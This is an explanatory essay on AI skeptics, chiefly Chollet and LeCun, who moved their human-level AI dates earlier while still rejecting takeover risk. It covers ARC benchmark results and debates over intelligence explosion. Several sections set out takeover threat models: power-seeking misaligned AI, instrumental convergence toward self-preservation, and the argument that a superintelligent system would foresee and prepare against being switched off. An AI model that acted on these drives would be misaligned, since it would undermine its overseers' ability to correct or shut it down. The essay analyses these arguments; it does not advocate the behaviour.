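# AI skeptics who brought human-level AI closer and still reject takeover risk

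## The argument that human-level AI could take over, premise by premise

Human-level AI means artificial intelligence that can do about everything a human mind can do. Researchers have long disagreed about when it will arrive and whether it could lead to a takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control over humanity against its will, with or without human extinction. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, with Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and pioneer of modern AI, who thinks it is effectively zero.

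After 2022, some of the people near LeCun's end of that range said that human-level AI might come sooner than they had thought, but they did not become more afraid of it. A person's timeline, or estimate of when human-level AI will arrive, bears on only part of the case for worry, so these two positions can be consistent, though in some cases they may contradict each other.

### The five steps

The case runs roughly like this:

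1. People build human-level AI.
2. That AI, or a successor to it, becomes much more capable than people.
3. Some of these very capable systems pursue aims that their makers did not intend.
4. In pursuing those aims the systems seek power over people, and they could win it.
5. People fail to stop them.

The classic form of the argument comes from the mathematician I. J. Good and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design even better ones. This loop, in which AI improves AI faster and faster until it far exceeds human ability, is usually called an intelligence explosion. Good added a condition, which Bostrom quotes in a passage of *Superintelligence* (2014) reproduced by the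 e-book service Bookmate, that the machine be "docile enough" to tell people how to control it.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) defends two theses that he used again in the book. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a brilliant machine might care only about counting the grains of sand on a particular island. The instrumental convergence thesis is that certain intermediate goals help with almost any final goal, so intelligent agents will tend to pursue them. These include staying in existence and keeping one's present goals intact. Bostrom thinks the second may matter more than survival for software, since a program can make exact copies of itself.

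Few people in the current debate deny outright that human-level AI is possible, but some do. In his 2019 article *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell quotes a report in which the AI100 organization called superhuman robots probably impossible. He finds no argument for this in the report, and asks what could show that no physically possible arrangement of atoms outperforms a human brain.

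The claim about growth beyond human level is less settled. *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes the usual mechanism. Training a model takes perhaps 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as running it, so a company that had trained one automated AI researcher could run a great many copies to work on improving AI. Someone would still have to build the data centers, though better algorithms can extract more from the same hardware. In a large 2023 survey of machine-learning researchers, 53% gave at least even odds to such a loop speeding up technological progress more than tenfold within five years. The AI researcher François Chollet rejects the idea of an intelligence explosion and argued against it in a well-known 2017 essay. Even without one, AI could slowly become superintelligent, meaning far more capable than the best humans in nearly every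 field. A slow rise would give people more time to notice trouble and respond, so the speed of growth matters at least as much to whether they could stop a takeover as to whether AI becomes superintelligent.

The next premise is misalignment, the pursuit of aims that the makers did not intend. Orthogonality shows only that a very intelligent system with bad aims is possible, not that anyone will build one. To argue that someone will, Russell makes an engineering claim that designers give a machine a fixed objective, that they cannot specify it completely, and that a capable enough machine will act on whatever they left out. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) takes as a premise that systems which would never seek power in unintended ways, on any input they meet in use, will be much harder to build than systems which would do so but still look attractive to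 deploy.

The dispute about power-seeking is over whether a machine needs anything like an instinct before it will resist being switched off. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped to found modern AI, thinks it doesn't. When a skeptical reporter for Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) asked him whether the chatbot Claude has a survival instinct, he answered with a general argument about any sufficiently intelligent agent that can set itself subgoals. Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren’t* argues the opposite, saying that this argument relies too heavily on an analogy with evolved organisms, whereas a properly designed AI has conditional goals that people control from outside. A defender of the argument can accept this about properly designed AI and still ask how often designers will succeed in building it.

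The most common answer to how people could stop such systems is that they can always turn them off. Russell replies that a superintelligent machine will have foreseen the attempt and prepared for it, since it cannot reach its objective once it is off. His reply assumes a system far more capable than its operators. The off switch looks much more likely to work against a system that is only somewhat more capable, or one that many other systems monitor.

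### What a timeline leaves open

A timeline concerns only the first of these steps. Someone who used to expect human-level AI in 2060 and now expects it in 2030 may not have changed his views about what goals it will have or whether people can control it. Carlsmith, whose estimates run to 2070, says that his main arguments do not depend on any particular date. He allows that the timeline matters in one indirect way, by affecting how much evidence present-day systems give about the dangerous ones. Today's models are probably a better guide to human-level AI if it is five years away than if it is fifty years away.

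For comparing skeptics, the useful quantity is conditional risk, the probability of takeover given that human-level AI has been built. Write P(2) for the probability of the second step, supposing that the first has happened, P(3) for the probability of the third, supposing that the first two have happened, and so on. Then

conditional risk = P(2) × P(3) × P(4) × P(5).

A low estimate can come from moderate doubts about every step or from strong doubt about one. Someone who gives even odds to each of the four remaining steps arrives at about 6%, while someone who gives 90% to three of them and 1% to the other arrives at about 0.7%. One good counterargument could multiply the second person's estimate many times over.

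Some skeptics regard the number of steps in the argument as a reason to doubt it. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, quotes Michael Shermer, the founder of *Skeptic* magazine, who objects that doomsday scenarios need a long run of if-then contingencies and collapse if any of them fails. This point is correct but easy to misuse, because the probability of each step has to assume that the earlier steps have happened. A person who judges the last step while picturing a present-day chatbot will usually underestimate its probability.

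Carlsmith assigned probabilities to a similar chain of premises. His has six, because he counts the incentive to build such systems separately and adds a final premise that permanently disempowering humanity would be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. The systems he considers need not match people at everything, but they must make plans, understand how power over people would affect those plans, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, strategy or persuasion. He put the probability of such a catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%, and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. Both figures include the chance that nobody builds such systems by 2070, so his estimate of the risk if they are built must be somewhat higher. Likewise, when a skeptic says a takeover is unlikely by a given year, part of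 the reason may be doubt that human-level AI will exist by then.

### Arguments from distance

Some reasons for calm hold only while human-level AI is far away. The best-known of these arguments from distance comes from Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu. In an interview, he compared preventing AI from turning evil with fighting overpopulation on Mars, which he said might be a serious problem "hundreds of years from now" but was not productive to work on yet. Robohub's *The case against killer robots* (2015) relisted the interview on 27 February 2015, and the text survives in Splinter's article of the same title. At a conference in March 2016, Higginbotham (2016), in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, recorded the shorter version that people usually repeat: "Worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars."

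Ng granted that some AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, but said he did not know how to work productively on something so remote. He did not say that the risk would be low once the machines existed. Russell answered that when to start depends on how long a solution takes as well as on when the problem arrives. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work. He also rejected Ng's comparison to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, because nobody is moving billions of people there, whereas companies are spending heavily to build more capable AI. He suggested that a better comparison would be a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what anyone would breathe there. These replies have force even if Ng's dates were right, and if the dates were wrong, his argument fails anyway because it depends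 on the risk being remote.

Other reasons for calm do not depend on when human-level AI arrives. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and LeCun argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. In their view, evolution linked the two in our ancestors because intelligence helped violent primates win status and offspring. AI systems did not evolve by natural selection, they argued, so they have no survival instinct, and their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set. If Bostrom is right about intermediate goals, this argument fails whenever the system is built.

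The same person can use both sorts of argument, separately or together. A commenter in a 2015 forum thread, *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* (UFAI means "unfriendly AI"), summarized a video in which LeCun said that human-level AI was not near and agreed with Elon Musk that there would be important issues when it was. This secondhand account reads as an argument from distance. The Korean reporter 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, recounts that LeCun told an audience in Seoul in October 2026 that current AI is not clever enough to control humanity. He added that AI advances gradually in many areas, so no machine with superhuman powers could suddenly appear and rule. The point about gradual progress, if true, would still apply if machines improved enough to make the point about current AI obsolete.

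Field's survey of 111 AI experts gives some idea of how common each sort of reason is. 42% agreed that AGI (artificial general intelligence) is too far away to be worth worrying about. Field defined AGI as systems better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists, a more demanding standard than human-level AI. 37% agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, and 35% that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. These percentages are rough, because the sample is small and only about a tenth of those invited replied. Experts who believed that AIs will be tools also tended to believe that people can always turn them off. An expert who stopped believing that AGI is far away might well have other reasons not to worry, so his estimate of the risk need not change much.

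### Why the old dates came to look too distant

Field cites two earlier surveys in which the median expert expected AI to match or exceed human performance around 2060. Large language models (LLMs), neural networks trained first to predict text, cast doubt on such dates. OpenAI released GPT-3 in June 2020 and the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and Field notes that ChatGPT's release significantly affected experts' views of progress. One participant in the online discussion *Do confident short timelines make sense?* roughly estimated that GPT-3 wrote at about high-school level, GPT-4 (March 2023) at undergraduate level in every subject at once, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus (March 2024) at graduate level. The same participant conceded that this comparison overstates the models' abilities, since GPT-4 still made elementary arithmetic mistakes. By the end of 2024, according to Hastings-Woodhouse,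 OpenAI's o3 had raised the best score on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, from 2% to 25%. AI models were also beating human experts at AI research tasks when both had two hours, though not yet when both had eight.

By 2026, predictions that human-level AI would arrive soon were common among the people building these systems. In January, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, gave a 50% chance of AGI within the decade, defining AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive capabilities (Fortune, 2026). He thought it might require one or two more breakthroughs. In Seoul in October, LeCun said that current AI only replays knowledge people have already accumulated, except in mathematics and software development. By then the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were voicing concern about control, and the American industry was arguing over whether to slow down.

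### Who changed a date, and how firm the evidence is

Chollet is the clearest case. He shortened his estimate for human-level AI to about 2030 and still rejects the intelligence explosion. LeCun also shortened his estimate but later retreated from the shorter one, so the year of a quotation from him matters a good deal. His view of the danger has changed much less. Forlini (2026) reported it in October under the headline *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. The evidence is weakest for Kevin Kelly, who seems to have changed his tone about AI more than any predicted date. Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, argued in 2017 that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept.

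The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, the machine-learning researcher Michael Jordan, and the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan are other skeptics whose arguments belong in this dispute, regardless of when they expect human-level AI. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) accepts that AI carries many real risks but rejects the prediction that it will wipe out humanity by 2030. Because that prediction has a deadline, rejecting it does not by itself show how likely he thinks a takeover would be if human-level AI were built.

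## François Chollet moves his date for human-level AI to about 2030

François Chollet's forecast is based on a definition of intelligence that he published in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He was then at Google, where he spent nine years working on AI research and on Keras, a software library for building neural networks. He argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because engineers can make a system as skilled as they like by building in knowledge of the task or training it on enormous amounts of data. He proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills.

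The paper has a formula for this. Without its weights and its averaging over many tasks, it is roughly

intelligence = generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience).

Generalization difficulty is how far the situations a system must handle differ from those it has encountered. Priors are what the system knew about the task at the start, and experience is what it went through while learning. If two systems play a new game equally well, but one needed ten rounds of practice and the other ten million, the first is much more intelligent by this measure. A chess engine plays superbly but has almost no intelligence in this sense, because its skill came from its programmers or from millions of practice games.

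Chollet's later definition of AGI follows the same idea. ARC Prize, the foundation he started with the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A system could do most human jobs and still not meet this definition if it needed far more training than a person to learn each new one. His dates therefore refer to a fairly demanding version of human-level AI.

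### How the ARC puzzles work

The 2019 paper introduced a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require only knowledge that small children have, such as counting, simple geometry and the fact that objects hold together.

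Here is an invented puzzle of this type. In the first pair, the input is a black grid with a line of three blue cells on the left and a single blue cell on the right. In the output, the line is red. Perhaps lines turn red, or the leftmost shape does, or the largest shape does. The second input has the same line on the left but a blue square of four cells on the right, and in the output the square is red. Only the rule about the largest shape fits both pairs. The test input has a blue square of four cells, a blue L of five cells and a single blue cell, so the answer is the same grid with the L in red.

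A person needs two examples and a few seconds to learn this rule, while a neural network trained in the ordinary way might need thousands of examples, unless it had already learned the rule from similar puzzles. ARC Prize scores systems on unpublished puzzles to prevent this.

### Chollet's objection to large language models

In June 2024, Chollet told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel why he thought LLMs would not lead to human-level AI. According to the transcript, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Francois Chollet* (2024), he said that LLMs are very good at memorizing programs, meaning reusable procedures such as adding two numbers or putting a paragraph into the style of a sonnet. Training stores a vast number of these, and the model retrieves and combines some of them in response to a prompt. A bigger model has more procedures to draw on, so it does better on most tests. But he said that enlarging the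 store, which counts as adding priors in his formula, does not increase the system's intelligence "one bit".

He also thought that the LLM boom had slowed the field. "OpenAI basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years," he said, as quoted in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026). He argued that leading laboratories had stopped publishing their best research and that LLMs had absorbed the money and people that might have gone into other ideas. He called LLMs an off-ramp on the path to AGI, meaning that they lead away from human-level AI and that reaching it will take a different design. LeCun makes his own version of this off-ramp claim.

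Chollet claims that larger networks trained on more text will never be enough for human-level AI, and that work on LLMs slows progress toward an approach that would be. The two claims have fared very differently against the evidence since 2024.

Test scores supported Chollet's view when he gave the interview. GPT-3 had scored 0% on ARC-AGI-1 in 2020, and GPT-4o scored only 5% in 2024, though companies had made their models vastly larger in those four years. He and Knoop offered a million dollars in prizes for a real solution. That August, at a conference in Seattle, he attributed LLMs' apparent progress in some of their weak areas to superficial and brittle fixes, according to the forum post *François Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI*.

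### What happened to the scores

Four months after the Seattle talk, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1 within the contest's $10,000 limit on computing costs. A version that used 172 times as much computing power scored 87.5%. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public practice puzzles, but not on the puzzles used to score it. In a statement reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2024), Chollet called the result a "surprising and important step-function increase" and said that all intuition about AI capabilities would need updating.

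Chollet denied that o3 was AGI, because it still failed some very easy puzzles. He predicted that a forthcoming second version of the test might hold o3 below 30% even with heavy computing, while a smart person without training would score above 95%. ARC Prize released that version, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025, and the forum post *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* reported the result. So Chollet was right that o3's ability was narrower than its first score suggested.

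Programs soon did well on the second version too. The best entry in the 2025 contest scored 24.03%. In the 2026 contest, whose results ARC Prize released on 4 December, four teams passed 85% and the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25% (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). All the winning programs are open source and run without an internet connection, so none of them can send the puzzles to a large commercial model.

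ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, instead puts the AI into small turn-based games without telling it the rules or the goal. The AI has to explore, guess what counts as winning, build a model of how the game works, and plan. The score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people, and the scoring squares that ratio. In an example from eWeek's *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test*, an AI that takes 100 steps where a person takes 10 earns 1%. A very low score can therefore come from a system that solves some levels inefficiently, and one critic complained that ARC Prize had designed the method to produce low scores.

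The first scores were low. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* lists 0.43% for OpenAI's model and 0.18% for Anthropic's. Later, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and ARC Prize published two scores for it, 62.7% and 99.9%.

The gap between Astra's two scores comes from the harness, the software that controls what the model remembers and which tools it can use. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. OpenAI's own adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations. The 99.9% run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 against $26,000. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even when its reasoning setting was "none".

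TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol had used the standard harness. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%, which is still a huge jump in one model generation. Sol's score was also low partly because of memory limits. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had passed the first level under the official conditions. Sol completed all six levels once it could keep its earlier reasoning.

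At the launch of ARC-AGI-3, Chollet argued that when people build elaborate scaffolding around a model, the scaffolding contains the human intelligence and the model merely executes it. This general objection is strong against a harness written for one particular game, but weaker against OpenAI's adapter, which uses features available to any developer and gives the model no information about the games. People playing the same games also remember their reasoning from one move to the next.

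Of Astra's results, its action count bears most directly on Chollet's definition. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and calculated the median number of actions used by those who finished each level. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than that median on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could win the games, but it says Astra has now passed human parity on this measure. However, the measure covers only experience gained inside the game. Chollet's formula would also count whatever Astra had learned in training that helped it play, which nobody outside OpenAI can estimate well.

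ARC Prize does not call Astra AGI. The games in ARC-AGI-3 are small and have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most of what people deal with. In December the updated GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with an adapter, so researchers can learn little more about the best models by testing them on ARC-AGI-3 with one.

### From ten years to five

Chollet announced his change of mind in August 2025, between the second and third versions of the test. He said that a year earlier he would have put AGI ten years away, and that he now put it about five years away, which moved his date from about 2034 to about 2030. The ten-year figure is his later recollection, so the size of the change is less certain than the new estimate. In March 2026 he gave a date of 2030 or the early 2030s, around the time of the sixth or seventh version of ARC. The listing for *How François Chollet Is Building A New Path To AGI*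 (2026), that month's episode of the startup investor Y Combinator's podcast Lightcone, includes a chapter called "AGI by 2030?"

Tying the date to a version of ARC fits his test for AGI. In his post about o3, he wrote that AGI will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. Each new version of ARC is an attempt to find such tasks. If ARC Prize keeps releasing one version a year, as it did in 2025 and 2026, the sixth will appear in 2029 and the seventh in 2030.

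Each version of the benchmark has lasted less time than the one before, though. ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years before o3, ARC-AGI-2 about twenty months before contest entries passed 85%, and ARC-AGI-3 a little over five months before Astra came close to a perfect score with OpenAI's adapter. According to a forum comment by intenex, Chollet wrote in February 2026 that models would saturate ARC-AGI-3 in about one year. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports that after Astra, he said progress was twice as fast as he had predicted and brought his AGI forecast forward. He does not seem to have given a new year, so his last dated estimate appears to be "about 2030", from March.

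He gave two reasons for the change in 2025. One was that AI systems had begun to adapt to a problem while working on it. Older types of LLM answer at once, using what they stored in training. A reasoning model such as o3 first writes out a long chain of intermediate steps, in which it can try an idea and switch to another if the first fails. Researchers call this test-time adaptation, and Chollet regards it as the first real sign of fluid intelligence (the ability to handle a new problem without a learned procedure) in systems built on LLMs.

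His other reason was that people were investing in a wider range of methods. He favors program synthesis, in which a computer searches for a short program that reproduces the examples it has seen. For the puzzle above, such a program might find the connected shapes, count the cells in each, and color the largest one red. The search is difficult because there are so many possible programs. With 100 basic operations to choose from, there are 100⁵, or ten billion, programs of just five steps. Chollet wants to use neural networks to estimate which ones are worth trying first.

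He already planned to combine deep learning with program synthesis when he spoke to Patel in 2024, and the Dwarkesh Podcast transcript has a chapter on the idea. He later changed his opinion of how soon it could work. He and Knoop founded the company Ndea to pursue it, and by 2026 he was talking about replacing neural networks altogether with compact symbolic programs. The Lightcone episode includes a question about whether AGI could fit into 10,000 lines of code.

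### Whether the evidence came from the wrong direction

Much of the progress that moved Chollet's date came from OpenAI, the company he had accused of setting AGI back. OpenAI builds its reasoning models on top of LLMs and pays for them with money from the LLM boom, which is some evidence against his claim that LLMs are an off-ramp on the path to AGI.

Chollet can fairly say that his claim about scaling has held up. In March 2026, more than six years after ARC-AGI-1 was released, LLMs that answer without test-time reasoning still did badly on it, despite far more training than GPT-3 had. The gains came when developers added something he had said was missing. Willison was unsure whether o3 should count as an LLM, since it clearly did much more than predict the next word. If it shouldn't, it isn't a counterexample to the view that LLMs alone are not enough.

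The claim about delay has fared worse. It implied that the money and talent going into LLMs were wasted as far as AGI was concerned, but LLM research produced the missing ingredient within six months of the interview. More varied research since 2020 might have found it earlier, but there is no way to check. Still, someone who believed in 2024 that LLMs led away from AGI should not have expected a system built on one to produce the result that halved Chollet's estimate. This is a problem for the claim even if o3 is not itself an LLM, because researchers reached it by working on LLMs.

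Astra's behavior complicates this further because it resembles what Chollet recommended. While playing, it wrote notes in a compact shorthand it had invented, recording where objects were and what actions did. In a separate trial where it could run code, it wrote new software for each game. For a maze with guards, it started with a program to find routes, then added one for combat and another to predict the patrols. This is program synthesis in a loose sense, but a large neural network wrote the programs, and Ndea hopes not to need one. The results therefore support Chollet's view of what AI systems lacked more than his view of who would supply it. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, found it "extraordinarily" vindicating to see an OpenAI product build symbolic models of the world, as he had long urged, though he added that nobody yet knows how robust the ability is.

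Some critics also complain that Chollet moves the goalposts. He wrote in his 2019 paper that ARC could measure "a human-like form of general fluid intelligence", and the 2024 prize announcement placed a solution on the critical path to AGI. After machines solved ARC-AGI-1, he said they were not AGI and released a harder test. The complaint is partly fair, because the early descriptions led people to expect more from a solution than he later said it showed. But a step can be necessary for AGI without being the last one, and he correctly predicted, before anyone had tested o3 on ARC-AGI-2, that it would do poorly there.

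One could also accept everything Chollet says about the limits of LLMs and still reject his date. His date assumes that program synthesis, or something close to it, is the key to AGI and that researchers will solve the remaining problems in about five years. His criticisms of LLMs are not evidence for either assumption. Other prominent critics of LLMs, including LeCun, the neuroscience entrepreneur Jeff Hawkins and the reinforcement learning pioneer Richard Sutton, have each proposed a different approach to AGI and at times expressed hope that it could succeed fairly soon. These approaches cannot all be the key, and researchers have often been too optimistic about their own methods.

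This separation would work well if Chollet had based his forecast on program synthesis alone. It works less well because his other reason was test-time adaptation, and the systems that adapt best are built on LLMs. Someone who thinks program synthesis will fail could still agree that o3 and Astra make 2030 more plausible than it looked in 2024.

It also matters to the argument about takeover which design reaches human level first. If human-level AI grows out of LLMs, today's models are some guide to how it will behave. A few thousand lines of symbolic code from Ndea might share few of those models' faults and few of the habits their developers trained into them. Chollet's main reason for staying calm applies to any design, because he denies that any AI could improve itself in a runaway loop.

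## Chollet's case against an intelligence explosion

In his late 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*, Chollet argued against a later version of Good's idea, in which a runaway loop begins with a "seed AI" slightly better than people at solving problems.

Chollet's argument is about how quickly AI can become more capable, and so how long people would have to respond. It has no bearing on how likely an AI is to have bad aims.

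### The argument of 2017

Chollet begins by denying that intelligence is a quantity inside the brain that engineers could turn up. All the intelligent systems we know are specialized, he says, including the brains of octopuses and humans. He imagines a newborn human brain in an octopus's body and doubts that it would learn to use its eight arms or survive more than a few days. A human brain is built for a body with hands that grab and eyes on a moving head. It also needs other people, since children who grow up in the wild do not develop human intelligence. He cites the no free lunch theorem, which shows that no problem-solving method beats random guessing on average across all possible problems. He concludes that a better brain would achieve little alone, just as a faster conveyor belt does not by itself speed up a factory.

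He then argues that if brainpower were what limits achievement, people with extremely high IQs would solve problems that nobody else could and gain exceptional control over the world, but in practice they don't. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would probably have spoken one language of fewer than 5,000 words and never learned to read. The difference today is civilization, which holds most of our intelligence in books, computers and institutions. Chollet expects civilization to produce superhuman AI eventually, but he thinks such an AI could not build something smarter than itself, just as a single person could not.

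Finally, he claims that the world is already full of self-improving systems and that they do not explode. Better factory robots make better factory robots, and a larger empire can raise a larger army. Sooner or later some other part of the system becomes a bottleneck, or opponents react. His main example is science, perhaps the closest thing we have to AI that improves AI. He says that physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950, and that mathematics advances no faster than it did in 1920. As knowledge grows, researchers need longer training and work in narrower fields. In the AI Podcast's *François Chollet: Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, he says that the rising number of published papers measures the resources science consumes rather than its progress.

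This claim about growth matters most. Someone who expects an explosion can accept that a brain in a jar would be useless and that lone geniuses achieve little, because a real AI would have the internet, software tools and thousands of copies of itself to work with. But those advantages won't produce an explosion if progress gets harder as fast as the researchers improve.

### Replies from Yudkowsky and Barak

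Eliezer Yudkowsky, who coined the term "seed AI" in 1998, answered the essay passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*, published in December 2017 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he works. He points out that the no free lunch theorem averages over every possible world, including worlds where the past is no guide to the future. Our world has regularities, and some methods are better than others at finding them.

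His example is a coin that may be biased. A rule that always gives heads a 73% chance is perfect for a coin with that bias and bad for most others. Laplace's rule of succession bases its prediction on the flips so far. After M heads and N tails, it gives the next flip a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) of landing heads, which is about 67% after 150 heads and 75 tails. It works for a coin with any bias, but it would never detect a strict alternation between heads and tails, which a person would spot at once. A person is therefore a more general predictor than Laplace's rule, though not a perfectly general one, and a machine could be more general than a person.

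Chollet's later work makes this reply hard for him to reject. His 2019 measure ranks systems by how efficiently they learn unfamiliar tasks, and the formula allows scores above the human level.

Yudkowsky also objects to drawing conclusions from gifted people. Human brains are all about the same size and design, so the differences between them are weak evidence of what a very different system could do. The limits of the cleverest chimpanzee, for example, would not show that humans could not reach the Moon. He answers the claim that intelligence needs a civilization with the example of AlphaGo Zero, which played against itself for three days and surpassed everything people had learned about Go.

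Go is a convenient case, because the rules are fixed and a practice game takes very little computing. AI researchers have to run experiments on expensive computers, and they often disagree about what counts as a good result. Yudkowsky asks critics to explain why designing AI should differ from Go, and these are at least plausible reasons. He accepts that these differences would slow a machine down. He guesses that if AI researchers thought a thousand times faster but had ordinary computers, progress might be only fifty times faster.

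On growth, he answers that the world economy has kept growing exponentially despite every bottleneck. He broadly agrees that science has advanced linearly in recent history, but he blames human bureaucracy and gives no evidence for this in the reply. The economy is a better counterexample, though it doesn't show how AI research in particular progresses.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak (2017), in *On the impossibility of intelligence explosion*, agreed with Chollet that intelligence alone rarely explains a person's influence. But he thought that science was accelerating because scientists use the products of earlier science. Computer simulations help physicists, and quantum physics helps engineers build computers. He added that a simulated population of average humans would speed up discovery if it were large and fast enough. This claim is more modest than Yudkowsky's and harder to dismiss,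 since Chollet credits civilization with achievements beyond any individual brain.

### A model of the loop

Yudkowsky, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, identifies the key issue as returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much more intelligence a system gains by spending what it has on improving itself. Economists have an equation for a similar question about technology. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives the version that recent work on AI uses:

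dA/dt = c·L^λ·A^(1−β)

A is the efficiency of AI software, or how much thinking it gets out of a given amount of computing power. L is research labor, and c is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how much harder the next improvement becomes as the easy ones run out.

While people do the research, L depends on hiring. Once AI does all of it, L equals the computing power available, C, multiplied by A, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips do twice as much research. Substituting this gives

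dA/dt = c·C^λ·A^(1+λ−β).

If C stays fixed, A's doubling time is proportional to A^(β−λ), so each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The table shows three cases, assuming that the first doubling takes a year.

| λ | β | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time to reach 8 times the starting level | Time to reach 1,024 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.87 | 2.6 years | 5.8 years |
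| 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.32 | 4.1 years | 47 years |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 2 | 7 years | 1,023 years |

In the first case, each improvement speeds up the next. In the second, improvement slows down but never stops. The third is Chollet's straight line, in which A rises by the same amount every year. This requires β = 1 + λ, which is a stronger claim than he needs, since any β greater than λ prevents an explosion.

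The equation also shows why slow progress in science is weaker evidence against an intelligence explosion than it seems. With a fixed number of human researchers, each doubling takes 2^β times as long as the last. In the first row of the table, 2^β is 1.32, so progress would keep slowing as long as people did the research but would speed up once AI did it. Better AI software immediately supplies more AI labor, whereas discoveries in physics don't create more physicists.

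Chollet can answer that the number of scientists has grown enormously anyway, and that progress still looks linear to him. Whether it looks linear depends on the scale. Ord cites chess programs, whose Elo ratings have risen in roughly a straight line. But Elo is logarithmic, so the odds that a program beats a player of fixed strength have grown exponentially. Physics has no agreed scale for progress, so the linear trend Chollet sees may come from his way of counting discoveries as much as from physics itself.

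A more useful test compares growth rates. If the research workforce grows at a steady rate g, the equation implies that A eventually grows at the rate λg/β. So if AI software has improved faster than the effort spent on it has grown, λ is probably greater than β, and the loop would speed up. The test is hard to apply to AI because the computing power available for experiments has also grown, and it is unclear how much of the improvement came from that.

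Nobody knows λ and β well enough to choose a row of the table with confidence. The first two rows differ only in β, and a modest error in measuring it could lead us to choose the wrong one. Ord warns that the measurements we can make are rough, and that even good measurements over a limited period cannot establish what happens later, because the returns may change as A rises.

### How short a round can get

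Taken literally, the first row of the table has A reaching infinity after about 7.7 years. Ord explains that this comes partly from treating improvement as continuous. In reality, a person or an AI has to finish an improved system before that system can start on the next one. Ord calls the length of one such round the generation time. If the generation time has a minimum, only a limited number of rounds fit into a year, so A stays finite however much each round adds.

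A round of improvement can take seconds if the AI only rewrites the software around a model. Training a new model takes months, and inventing a new way to make chips can take decades. Ord says that the very short rounds improve only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, so their gains would probably run out quickly if nothing else changed. He recounts that in 2025 Eth and Davidson considered an AI that repeatedly shortens the training of its successors, but did not suggest that this could go on forever.

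Ord thinks it plausible that growth will speed up while AI takes over research from people, continue for a time at a fast but steady exponential rate, and then level off. On this path, Chollet would be right that bottlenecks stop a runaway process, but they might stop it only after AI had become far more capable than people.

### Evidence from inside Anthropic

The best evidence that AI has begun to speed up AI research comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. From August to October 2026, its staff worked at Anthropic, where they interviewed about fifteen people and examined internal data. They published the results on 5 November 2026 as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

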